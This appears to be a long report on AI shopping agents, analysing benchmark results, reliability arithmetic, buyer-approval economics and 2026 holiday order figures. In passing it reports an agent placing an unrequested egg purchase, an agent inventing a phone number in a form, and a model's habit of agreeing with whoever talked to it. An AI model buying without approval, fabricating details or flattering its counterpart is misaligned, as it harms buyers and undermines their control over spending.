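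In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma compared five models with data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a listing's low rank had less effect on whether they inspected it. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, which the researchers did not see in people. An agent may therefore search more thoroughly than its owner would and still be biased by a listing's position.

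The published results on first offers, on dark patterns and from Project Vend come from tests of models from 2024 and 2025. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their makers have since released much stronger models. Those models may compare offers more thoroughly or detect a pre-ticked box, but better general ability does not prove that they do.

### From a test shop to a real purchase

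Claudius's mistakes as a shopkeeper are a poor guide to the mistakes a shopping agent would make. Claudius worked for weeks, set its own prices and dealt with colleagues who enjoyed tricking it. A shopping agent usually makes one purchase at a price the shop has set, so it can't sell at a loss or give away stock.

Claudius made many of its mistakes because it was too willing to agree with whoever was talking to it, a habit Anthropic suspects came from training the model to be helpful. A shopping agent with the same habit could accept an extended warranty offered by a seller's chatbot. Requiring the agent to check the total against the buyer's limit before paying might help, much as compulsory price checks helped Claudius.

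Simulated shops also leave out what happens after the sale. In ACES, buyers cannot return a product they dislike. Returns make a poor choice cheaper for the buyer, although the shop then bears some of the cost. Bad reviews can also drive customers away from a restaurant that invents awards, but the businesses in Magentic Marketplace had no record of past conduct. On the other hand, ACES sellers could rewrite a description only once, while a real seller could keep changing it until agents bought more.

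Not every bad purchase is the agent's fault. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large merchants in detail and could not confirm from the published terms that any offer met a buyer's conditions, because each merchant left either the total price or a refund term unclear. An agent may read everything on such a site correctly and still go over budget.

Buyer approval catches only some of an agent's errors of choice. A person who checks the order will probably notice a vase they did not ask for, but they are unlikely to notice that the agent ignored a cheaper kettle further down the page, because the approval screen shows only the one it chose. Instant Checkout had the same limitation, since ChatGPT selected the products that the buyer saw. None of these experiments tested Instant Checkout. But such errors are unlikely to explain its low sales, because a buyer who cannot see a better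 option has no reason to abandon the purchase.

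## What shopping benchmarks measured and what they left out, 2025 and 2026

Studies such as ACES and Magentic Marketplace looked for bias in what agents choose, while benchmarks count how many set tasks agents complete correctly. Researchers published several shopping benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. Five of them together cover most of a purchase, from working out what the buyer wants to submitting the order, but none involves an actual payment.

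### Finding a product and buying one

Three of the tests end once the agent has picked a product. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 150 requests on live shopping sites. Starting from 50 requests in older benchmarks, GPT-4o wrote new ones and added conditions, such as a minimum customer rating, free delivery or sorting by lowest price. An attempt succeeded only if the result met every condition. The open-source agent Browser Use had the highest success rate, at 32%, and OpenAI's and Google's deep research products each reached 30%. On average, the browser agents completed 28.5% of the easy requests and about 10% of the hard ones.

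Some of these failures had mundane causes. One agent could not filter by price because its software could not drag a slider. Others typed an overly specific search and did not try a broader one when it found nothing.

In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) built profiles of shoppers from real Amazon purchases and reviews, then asked agents to find suitable products anywhere on the web. A language model checked each recommended product against a list of that shopper's requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search did best, meeting 37.9% of the requirements when the request named an exact product. In the same tests it found the right brand and type of product 86% of the time, so search was not its main weakness.

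Broken links lowered the scores. About a quarter of ChatGPT Search's recommendations failed for this reason, mostly because the linked page did not exist. About 70% of the recommendations that failed a price requirement were over budget. Kim and colleagues suggest this happens because prices change often and agents struggle to add up shipping, tax and discounts from different parts of a site.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), by researchers at the online marketplace Shopee, tested whether agents could find out what a buyer wants. Each of its 662 tasks puts some of the buyer's requirements in the request and others in a stored profile, and the agent learns the rest only if it asks the right question. The agent searches a catalogue of real Amazon products through software tools rather than web pages, and must recommend one product. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 57.1% of the tasks and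 GPT-5.4 on 47.0%. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request but only about 70% of those in the profile or behind a question. Almost every model opened the profile, so the difficulty was in using the information.

The other two tests go as far as the checkout. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) uses four simulated electronics shops filled with 4,421 real product listings. *ClawBench* has 153 everyday tasks on live websites, including 16 shopping tasks. The agent uses the real shop until it tries to place the order, when software in the browser blocks the request.

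| Test | Task | Sites | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShop | Find a product that meets several conditions | Live | Result meets every condition | 32% (Browser Use) |
| AgenticShop | Recommend products to a particular shopper | Live | Share of the shopper's requirements met | 37.9% (Claude Sonnet 4 with search) |
| EComAgentBench | Find out what the buyer wants and recommend one product | Simulated, without web pages | Exact product, or one that meets every requirement | 57.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
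| WebMall | Search, compare, fill a cart and check out | Simulated | Exactly the right offers, with no extras | 75% of full purchases (GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) |
| ClawBench | Complete an order up to the blocked final request | Live | AI judge compares the attempt with a person's | 62% of shopping tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because AgenticShop's figure is a share of requirements while the others are shares of tasks, and a request that counts as hard in one test might count as easy in another. Some groups of tasks are also very small. ClawBench's 62% is ten of 16 tasks, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 82%.

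The models tested are also old as of December 2026. The newest, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026, and none of the five papers covers the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models that followed. Peeters and colleagues compared two generations on the same tasks and found that GPT-5.4 completed over 10% more of them than GPT-4.1. Newer models would probably score higher again, but how much higher is unknown.

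### The cheapest motherboard in four shops

One WebMall task is "Find the cheapest offer for the Asrock B550 PHANTOM GAMING 4 and purchase it". More than one of WebMall's four shops may sell this computer motherboard under differently worded titles. The shops also have different layouts and product categories.

The agent has to search each shop, identify the listings for this exact board, and keep track of the prices across shops. It then returns to the cheapest offer, adds it to the cart, and fills in the shipping and billing forms. It has 50 steps to do all this, each a single action such as a click or a scroll. GPT-5.4 averaged about 23 to 25 steps per WebMall task when it could read the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of buttons and fields that browsers also provide to screen readers.

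The scoring program compares what the agent bought with the correct answer. The agent fails if it buys the right board from the second-cheapest shop, even if the difference is a dollar, or if it buys anything in addition to the right offer. This rule is clear, but it gives the same score to a slightly expensive purchase and a useless one, which a shopper would judge differently.

GPT-5.4 completed 75% of these full purchases when it had the accessibility tree and a notepad for storing what it found. It completed 62.5% without the notepad and 25% with only screenshots. These percentages fit a set of eight tasks, which would mean the notepad led to one more completed purchase.

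GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, completed every task that only involved filling a cart or checking out, as long as it had the accessibility tree. It scored at most 63% on finding the cheapest product and 64% on requests with vague requirements. In these shops, it could check out reliably but had more trouble choosing what to buy.

Qwen 3.6 Plus also completed 75% of the full purchases. With the notepad, it cost about $0.12 a task, compared with $0.56 for GPT-5.4. It was slightly better than GPT-5.4 at finding specific products (69% against 65%) but worse at finding the cheapest offer, handling vague requests and completing the simple cart and checkout tasks.

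### A DoorDash order that never went through

Live shops are harder for agents to use. In one ClawBench task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets on DoorDash with the fastest delivery. It searched for McDonald's, opened the restaurant's page and switched to the lunch and dinner menu to find the burger. It added the Big Mac for CA$8.79, chose the three sauces that the site required with the McNuggets, and added the 20-piece box for CA$18.99.

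At turn 110, the agent concluded that both items were correct. It reached the checkout page at turn 128 but did not finish choosing the fastest delivery or submit a valid order. The browser sent the kind of request that the test was designed to detect, but the request lacked the cart's identification number, so it could not have bought anything. The attempt took 161 actions and almost 13 minutes. People took a median of about four and a half minutes to complete a ClawBench task.

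The agent seems to have chosen the right product in this attempt, though *ClawBench* presents it as an example of a wrong choice. The paper faults the agent for choosing one 20-piece item instead of two 10-piece ones, but the instruction it prints asked for one 20-piece item. The attempt still failed because the agent did not complete the order.

An AI judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each attempt with a recording of a person doing the same task and decided whether it passed. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93% of Sonnet's attempts and 85% of GPT-5.4's. It passed one attempt at a task on the Make-A-Wish charity's site in which the agent had invented a phone number. A shop that received an order with a false number might be unable to deliver it.

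The researchers also read 26 of Sonnet's failed attempts across all task types. In eight, Sonnet ran into anti-bot barriers, in seven it stopped just before the final submission, and in five it got stuck at a login or sign-up page. Only four involved the wrong version of a product, apparently including the DoorDash order.

GPT-5.4's results offer the clearest comparison between the two tests. It completed every simple checkout in WebMall but only one of the 16 shopping tasks in ClawBench. Part of the gap must come from live websites, with their bot barriers and logins. But the recordings of at least half its ClawBench attempts contain no web requests, which means the agent gave up before loading a page. A poor fit between the model and the test's browser software may explain this better than difficulty with shopping. The researchers warn that their scores describe how each model performs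 with this particular software.

### Success once and success every time

Most of these scores are task success rates, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, usually with one attempt at each. The run counts in ClawBench and EComAgentBench work out to one per model and task. Someone who hands over the weekly grocery order needs to know how consistent the agent is over repeated attempts, which single-attempt scores don't measure.

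Agents with the same average score can differ in how consistently they complete a task. Suppose two agents both average 90% on ten tasks. One always completes the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of completing each task on any attempt. If each task is repeated eight times, the first agent succeeds on all eight attempts for nine of the ten tasks. The second has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight attempts at a given task.

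Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, then

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. The formula gives the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all successes. The researchers then average it over all the tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds on five of six attempts has a task success rate of 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the failure, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

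In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on τ-bench, and its chance of completing a retail task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. In these retail tasks, the agent plays a customer service worker, not a buyer, and must follow the shop's rules while talking to a simulated customer. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, describes the 115 of them as cancellations, returns, exchanges, address changes and requests for information.

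Much newer models are still less reliable when they have to succeed repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was 85.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on a single try and 73.7% on the stricter measure.

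These are single questions, not purchases, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong, so 85.8% does not predict how well agents would shop. The mistakes are still relevant because many browser agents rely partly on screenshots, and visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Shoppers can learn not to give an agent tasks it always fails, but occasional failures are harder to plan around.

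Kelly and colleagues also cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) for the finding that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. A rising success rate may therefore overstate how much more dependable an agent has become.

### Twenty steps in a row

A single order gives an agent many chances to fail. If an order takes 20 independent steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 67% of orders (0.98²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. To complete 95% of orders, it would need about 99.7% per step.

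These figures assume that the steps are independent, and real agents break that assumption in both directions.

If an agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, a 98% success rate per step becomes an effective 99%, and completed orders rise from 67% to 82%. It also matters which step goes wrong, because an agent can correct a misspelled search but can't take back a click on "Place order".

A mistake can also make the next one more likely. In ClawBench, Gemini 3 Flash sent an invalid command while trying to create a meeting poll, then repeated versions of it about 108 times until time ran out. Extra steps are not always a sign of careful checking, since failed attempts in that test were generally longer than successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 120 browser actions when it failed and 64 when it succeeded.

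Mistakes also tend to cluster in certain tasks. In EComAgentBench, GPT-5.4 met 81% of the buyers' requirements, and each task had about ten. If its misses had been random, it would have met every requirement in about 12% of tasks, but it did so in 47%. On Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. With random errors, it would have had a 70% chance of getting 16 in a row right, but the measured figure was 92.4%. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can thus make an agent look less dependable than it is.

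### How many wrong orders a shopper can afford

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a correct order saves the buyer $2 worth of time, and a wrong one costs $30 in return postage, effort and delay. These amounts are invented. If *e* is the share of orders that are wrong, the agent is worth using when

2(1 − *e*) − 30*e* > 0,

which means that *e* must be below 6.25%. One wrong order cancels the benefit of 15 correct ones.

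Now add buyer approval. Say that checking each order takes $0.40 worth of the buyer's time and stops 90% of the wrong orders, at no other cost. The condition becomes

2(1 − *e*) − (0.1 × 30*e*) − 0.40 > 0,

and the limit rises to 32%. An agent that makes a mistake in one order out of four would be a nuisance without approval and, on these figures, worth having with it.

| Assumptions | Highest share of wrong orders at which the agent is worth using |
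|---|---|
| No approval | 6.25% |
| No approval, and running the agent costs $0.56 | 4.5% |
| Approval costs $0.40 and stops 90% of wrong orders | 32% |
| Approval costs $0.40 and stops 50% of wrong orders | 9.4% |
| Approval costs $1.50 and stops 90% of wrong orders | 10% |

The benefit of approval disappears quickly if the check is slow or the buyer misses half of the mistakes. Approval can also stop being worthwhile as agents improve, because at $0.40 a check it saves more than it costs only if more than about 1.5% of orders are wrong.

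The $0.56 in the table is the cost per WebMall task for GPT-5.4 with the notepad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per task in ClawBench, so on the assumptions above it would lose money even if it never made a mistake. Subscribers do not pay this amount directly, but the company running the agent has to cover it.

A benchmark's failure rate can't be used directly in these formulas, because the formulas count wrong orders and most failures in the ClawBench sample were orders or forms that the agent never submitted. Those failures waste time but leave the buyer with nothing to return. An agent that fails 38% of its tasks could still be useful if it nearly always fails by stopping before it submits an order. The most useful figure for a shopper would be the share of submitted orders that were wrong, but that is not a headline result in any of the five tests.

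### When the shop is the obstacle

When an agent fails on a live website, the shop may be partly responsible. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, the October 2026 pilot study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues at Evolutionairy AI, used the same request at different shops. A commercial partner that runs a shopping agent supplied 240 of the 330 shops whose prices the researchers checked.

The study used two declared agents, a simple program that downloads pages and an automated browser. Neither could read the home page at 105 of 555 sites. Of these, 76 blocked both agents, and the rest had other problems, such as pages that did not load.

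Twenty-five sites let the simple program read the home page but turned away the browser, and ten did the opposite, so being a declared agent wasn't the only thing that affected access. Because the researchers sent no undeclared visitor for comparison, they can't tell how many sites would have refused any automated program, or anyone on the same network.

Only 18 of the 330 shops published enough information to work out the full price of one item sent to a New York address. Another 178 did not, 137 because of tax and 41 because of shipping. The check was inconclusive for the remaining 134, for instance because the program could not read the page. Among the shops with a clear answer, about 9% published enough.

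The true number is probably higher. The researchers counted the price as unknown if a shop mentioned tax without giving a rate, although an agent could look up New York's rate. When an AI model reviewed a sample of verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 57% of the failing verdicts, and most of the errors it found had made shops look worse than they were. The study is a pilot that checked one product page per shop once with each program, and it doesn't show that missing prices lead to bad purchases.

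Some benchmark failures may not be the agent's mistakes. AgenticShop, for example, counts a product that goes over budget against the agent, although the shop may not have published its tax or delivery charge.

### Which failures the tests could have predicted

The tests are best at predicting browser agents' visible mistakes. Agents tested on DeepShop missed filters, as Operator had, and those tested on ClawBench got stuck at logins, much as ChatGPT agent did at Harris Teeter. The results could help the makers of later agents understand such failures, but they came too late for the makers of the first ones. Lyu and colleagues published DeepShop five months after OpenAI launched Operator, and ClawBench appeared in April 2026, a month after OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout.

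None of the five benchmarks would have caught Operator's unrequested egg order. When a WebMall task asks only for product links, WebMall scores only the links, so an agent that also bought something would lose no points. ClawBench fails an agent that stops before the final submission, yet OpenAI had told Operator to stop at that point and ask the buyer. An agent trained to score well on such a test might become less cautious with real money. A fairer test would include a simulated buyer who sometimes refuses the purchase.

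The tests also leave out deliberate fraud, so researchers had to build separate experiments to study fake shops, hidden instructions and misleading page designs. A high score on WebMall is no evidence that an agent would have recognised Guardio's fake Walmart site.

Of the deployments that were scaled back, Instant Checkout's outcome would have been the hardest to predict from these benchmarks. ChatGPT did not have to operate a shop's pages, so neither the bot barriers in ClawBench nor the checkout forms in WebMall applied to it. EComAgentBench comes closest to what ChatGPT did, because its agents recommend a product without operating web pages. OpenAI could have taken a low score on it as a sign that ChatGPT's recommendations might not match what buyers wanted. But even a perfect score would not have addressed the limited number of connected Shopify merchants, the limit of one item per order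 or Walmart's loss of its own cart. The benchmarks also do not measure conversion rates, because their simulated shoppers have already decided to buy.

Retailers' decisions are equally hard to predict from a benchmark score. Simulated shops don't block agents, and a live test records only the barriers in place that day. When Amazon began to block Muse in September 2026, Meta's agent could no longer shop there, although its abilities had not declined.

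## Purchasing agents return with limits and buyer approval, April to December 2026

On Black Friday, November 27, 2026, the payments company Stripe recorded its busiest day yet for purchases by AI agents. Many of that season's agent orders came from browser agents, which had struggled in 2025. In the months after OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout, AI companies, retailers and payment firms had added fuller carts, spending limits and ways for agents to identify themselves.

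### Carts and linked accounts

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), launched in January 2026, serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol. By late March, Google had added multi-item baskets and links to loyalty memberships, two features merchants had found lacking in Instant Checkout. In the earlier grocery example, a loyalty member could then buy all three items in one order and get the discount.

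Shopping in ChatGPT improved in a similar way. Wahba reports that Target's customers can describe an occasion in ChatGPT, get product suggestions and buy the products in a single checkout.

Google's route offered better carts but drew few of the agent orders placed with merchants that use Forter, a fraud-prevention company. Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026), a report on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, attributes only 2% of those orders in the week of November 23 to Google. Shops must support UCP before anyone can buy through it, so the share may be low because few shops did. The low share is still a reason to doubt that the one-item limit was the main obstacle to in-chat checkout.

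Product data remains a problem for every kind of agent. A PYMNTS survey found that only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read.

### Conditions at Shopify, Walmart and Home Depot

Shopify had prohibited automated payments without a final review step since July 2025. It now offers browser agents tools for using its checkout, and the agent places the order after the buyer confirms. The tools should help with failures like the ClawBench skincare order, which ended while the agent was still typing an address. The buyer still has to be available to confirm, and may approve a poor choice without noticing.

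On October 21, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents. With a Profile, the customer can approve every order or let the agent buy by itself up to a limit of $50, $100 or $200. The agent never sees the customer's card number (Rijo, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, 2026).

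A spending limit enforced by the shop is a stronger safeguard than Operator's instruction to ask before buying, because it applies even if the model doesn't follow instructions. But it only protects against expensive mistakes. Even the lowest limit would have allowed Operator's unrequested eggs, which cost $31.43, and would also allow a $31 black kettle. The buyer would have had a chance to stop either purchase only if every order required approval.

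The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart will keep agents' purchases separate from customers' personal orders. That would make it easier to see what an agent bought and to keep its browsing from distorting the customer's recommendations. But if the purchases are also delivered separately, this could bring back the "five boxes" problem that Walmart blamed for Instant Checkout's low sales.

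According to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026), Walmart considers its ordinary website slow and error-prone for automated programs and intends the Gateway to be an easier route. The Gateway was to start as a beta for companies and developers, so it probably handled few holiday orders.

Walmart planned to open Agent Profiles within a month of the announcement, in November. It is unclear whether they opened on time. Even if they did, the Profiles would have been less than four weeks old on Black Friday, too new to explain much of the growth in agent orders since September.

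Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company would admit agents provided they identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for, PYMNTS reports. In late October, Home Depot was still discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

The requirement addresses the complaint Amazon made about Comet and later about Muse, that it could not tell who was operating the agent. Forter mentions Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth, which let an agent sign each request to prove its identity. Home Depot also wants to know who the customer is, which could help it handle returns and disputed payments.

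### Muse, Dots and the wallets they can use

Meta's Muse became the most active purchasing agent on Forter's network within weeks of its September launch. Like Operator, it uses shops' own pages, but it is free, whereas Operator at first required a $200-a-month subscription. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

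Muse therefore solves the price problem for its users but not for Meta. Landymore (2026) writes in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that agents cost more to run than chatbots and that Meta hopes to cover the cost with transaction fees from online checkouts. OpenAI's 4% fee on Shopify orders had been based on the same idea. Merchants seem resigned to such charges, since 80% of those in a PYMNTS survey expected to pay a fee or commission on agents' sales.

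OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. The wider release came two days after Cyber Monday, so it did not contribute to the November figures.

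Connected accounts save users from logging in repeatedly, which had been one of Operator's main annoyances. They also recreate the conditions of the egg order, so preventing another unapproved purchase depends on the agent reliably asking before it pays, or on a control outside the model that can stop the payment.

Payment wallets can provide that second kind of control. Wahba describes OpenAI's Wallet, introduced in November, as letting agents pay within limits the customer sets. *What Link data tells us about AI spending*, published by Stripe, states that customers of its wallet, Link, also set spending controls, and that agents can then buy from any seller on Stripe. Unlike Walmart's limits, a wallet's limits can apply at more than one shop.

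A wallet receives the amount and the seller, so it can refuse a $900 television to an agent with a $500 limit. But it may have little information about what the customer wanted, so it can't easily detect that a $450 television lacks a feature the buyer needs for games.

### What the agents got wrong

That example comes from the Visa benchmark mentioned earlier, in which agents passed about 57% of attempts. Visa told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and sent each on 15 shopping trips, for a total of 330. Wahba reports that many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to suit video games, which led to many wrong purchases.

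Visa counted a trip as a success if the agent bought or merely suggested something that suited the shopper's needs, so the share of trips that ended in a correct purchase may have been lower than 57%. Three products are also too few to represent everything people buy, and two of them are complicated. An agent that never asks about games might still do well with simpler purchases, such as dishwasher tablets.

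In most of these errors the agent chose the wrong product, and a buyer could easily approve the wrong television and notice the missing feature only after plugging in a games console. Having the agent ask one more question before it starts looking would help more than adding another confirmation step.

Fake shops were also still a danger. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned just before Black Friday that AI tools were accidentally steering people toward online shops that scammers had built with AI. Recommending a fake shop helps the scammer more than Comet did in Guardio's 2025 experiment, where it only failed to notice the fraud. A wallet limit can reduce the loss, but Walmart's protections cover only purchases from Walmart itself.

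It was still unsettled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Rijo raises this question about Walmart's Profiles, which hide the card number but do not by themselves settle who is liable when an agent orders the wrong thing. Landymore links to a November report by the news site TechCrunch that more banks considered customers who use AI agents responsible for their own losses, even after a hack.

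### How many orders agents placed

Reports on the holiday season made agent purchasing look like both a success and a failure. Forter found 197 times as many agent orders on its network from November 26 to 30 as in the 2025 peak season. But Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, first published on the blog No Hacks, put agents' share at about one order in 6,150.

Both can be true because the first figure compares agents with their own past and the second compares them with all shoppers. Imagine a group of shops that receives ten million orders each season. If agents place one order in 6,150, that is about 1,626 orders. If that is 197 times the previous year's number, agents placed about eight orders in 2025. (The two figures come from different sources, so this only shows that they are compatible.)

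The 2025 base of agent purchases does seem to have been tiny. The bot-detection company HUMAN Security found that payment and checkout attempts made up just over 2% of the agent traffic it verified during that year's Black Friday period, up from less than 1% in October. More than four-fifths of the activity was on product and search pages.

Stripe's data allow a rough check on the one-in-6,150 figure. Landymore, citing The New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The average agent order on Forter's network that season was $218, so $20 million would be about 92,000 orders. FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* reports that Stripe handled more than 578 million transactions over the same four days of 2025. By this estimate, about one in 6,300 Stripe transactions was an agent order.

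This calculation uses an average from another company and a total from the previous year. Manic may have used some of the same figures, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Stripe's total includes payments that few people would delegate to a shopping agent, such as newsletter subscriptions. Agents' share of the orders they could realistically have placed was therefore somewhat higher, but would still have been very small.

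The $20 million in agents' orders is 0.05% of the more than $40 billion Stripe processed in 2025. Agents' share was higher by value than by number of payments because their orders were about three times as large as the average Stripe payment.

The growth figures also differ widely. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that spending through agents on Stripe reached 115 times its level on September 1, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. Ehsan's *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (2026) reports that Shopify's figure was 3.3 times last Black Friday's sales, but notes that nobody had given the channel's size in dollars.

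The starting points explain much of this. Stripe's $20 million averages $5 million a day. If the 115-fold rise compares an average day in that period with September 1, agents spent only about $43,000 through Stripe on September 1. Shopify may have started from a larger base, because its earlier figures counted orders from AI chats, which can include purchases that people completed themselves.

Reports on "AI-influenced" sales give much larger numbers. Forter distinguishes three measures. If a shopper asks a chatbot which kettle to buy and later orders it from a shop, AI influenced the sale. If the shopper reaches the shop by clicking a link in the chatbot, the visit also counts as AI-referred. The purchase counts as an agent order only if the agent places it.

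Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025) cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents drove $14.2 billion in global sales on Black Friday 2025. Before that year's Cyber Week, Salesforce had forecast that agents would influence $73 billion in sales. That was more than a fifth of the $336.6 billion spent that week, though agents placed almost none of those orders themselves.

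| Figure | What it counts | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 197 times (Forter) | Orders agents placed, November 26–30, 2026 | Forter's 2025 peak season |
| 16 times (Forter) | Orders agents placed, end of November 2026 | First week of September 2026 |
| 115 times (FinWave Japan) | Spending through agents on Stripe | September 1, 2026 |
| 3.3 times (Ehsan) | Sales that Shopify attributes to AI shopping agents | Black Friday 2025 |
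| 1 in 6,150 (Manic) | Orders agents placed | All orders |
| $14.2 billion (Reuters) | Sales that AI or agents helped bring about | Black Friday 2025 alone, worldwide |

Forter's figure of 197 also depends on how well the company recognises agents. In 2025, Comet identified itself to websites as ordinary Chrome, so a company counting agent orders could easily have missed those placed through it. If Forter's detection has improved since then, some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops and advises them not to block agents, so it benefits when agents look important. It is less clear that anyone benefits from its figures for average order size and the breakdown by agent.

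### Browser agents overtook the protocols

In the week of September 7, 15% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' own pages, and the rest used a protocol. By the week of November 23, the share going through shops' pages had risen to 80%.

These shares, combined with Forter's 16-fold growth since early September, give a rough estimate for each route. The table sets all agent orders in early September at 100. It treats the first two weeks of the month as alike, which may be slightly off.

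| Route | Early September | Late November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own pages | 15 | 1,280 | About 85 times |
| Commerce protocol | 85 | 320 | About 4 times |
| All agent orders | 100 | 1,600 | 16 times |

Protocol orders grew quickly, but browser agents accounted for most of the increase in agent orders. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, placed 19%, ChatGPT 18% and the startup agent Instinct 6%. Forter attributes another 2% to ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, so that label may cover one of its successors.

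Agents that use websites made for people ended up placing four times as many orders, which is surprising because Instant Checkout and the protocols were supposed to spare agents the trouble of using those sites. A browser agent can try any shop that doesn't block it, including one that supports no commerce protocol. Amazon's block on Muse shows the weakness of that approach, but Muse could still try plenty of other shops.

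Agent orders were also larger than direct purchases, averaging $218 in Forter's peak-season data compared with $98 when people bought directly. From September to November, 26% of agent orders were under $50 and another 46% were between $50 and $200. If Walmart's customers followed a similar pattern, about three-quarters of agent orders would exceed a $50 limit and need some other permission, while about 28% would exceed a $200 limit.

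FinWave Japan reports that flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40% of agent spending on Stripe in early and mid-November, while retail made up 63% on Black Friday. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* that some purchases exceeded $10,000. A wrong flight can cost far more than the $30 assumed for a wrong order in the earlier approval example, so checking travel purchases is well worth a minute of the buyer's time.

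On Forter's network, even food delivery orders by agents averaged $119, although chatbot purchases in China had suggested that people would begin with cheap, routine orders such as food and drinks. American users may save agents for purchases that take some research. A few large orders could also have raised the average, since 4% of agent orders were over $1,000.

### Better models, wider access or better approval

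Did agents sell more because they had become better at shopping, because more people could use them, or because buyers felt safer with limits and approval? A simple breakdown helps to narrow this down:

completed orders = people using agents × attempts per person × share of attempts completed.

The last factor cannot exceed 100%. Operator completed about 61% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web in 2025, so reaching 100% would multiply completed orders by about 1.6. Even an agent that improved from 10% to 100% would complete only ten times as many orders, which is less than the 16-fold growth Forter saw in three months. The number of people or attempts must have grown a lot as well.

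Better models could still have caused part of that growth, since a person who receives the right kettle is more likely to use an agent again. They were probably also necessary for it, because browser agents could not have placed most of Forter's agent orders if they still got stuck at cookie notices as often as ChatGPT agent did in July 2025. But a count of completed orders leaves out failed attempts, and Visa's results suggest there may have been many.

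The evidence that wider access contributed to the increase in agent orders is stronger. Muse, which was free and launched after the beginning of September, accounted for a little over half of the increase on Forter's network by late November. But Muse also launched with a newer model and a new design, so its success can't be attributed to price alone.

Stripe's figures for Black Friday also show the importance of new users. Spending through agents rose 95% from the previous Friday, the number of purchases 71% and the number of shoppers 49%. The average shopper therefore made about 15% more purchases and spent about 14% more on each one, but the increase in the number of shoppers contributed more to the growth in spending than either of these.

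According to Faisal, a third of the people who used purchasing agents on Black Friday were doing so for the first time. There were 49% more users than on the previous Friday, so the number of experienced users was about the same as the previous Friday's total. Over the whole weekend, 41% of users were new.

The increase from one Friday to the next is partly seasonal, because people buy more of almost everything on Black Friday, with or without AI. The rise between September and mid-November is harder to attribute to holiday discounts. FinWave Japan reports that agent spending on Stripe had reached about 80 times its September 1 level by mid-November.

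Buyer approval alone probably doesn't explain the return of purchasing agents, because the products that failed had it too. Operator was supposed to ask before it ordered, and Instant Checkout always did. In 2026, however, wallets began to enforce limits outside the model, so a buyer could let an agent pay without watching it. Stripe's Link introduced these controls together with access to every seller on Stripe, so it is unclear from Link's growth which of the two attracted customers.

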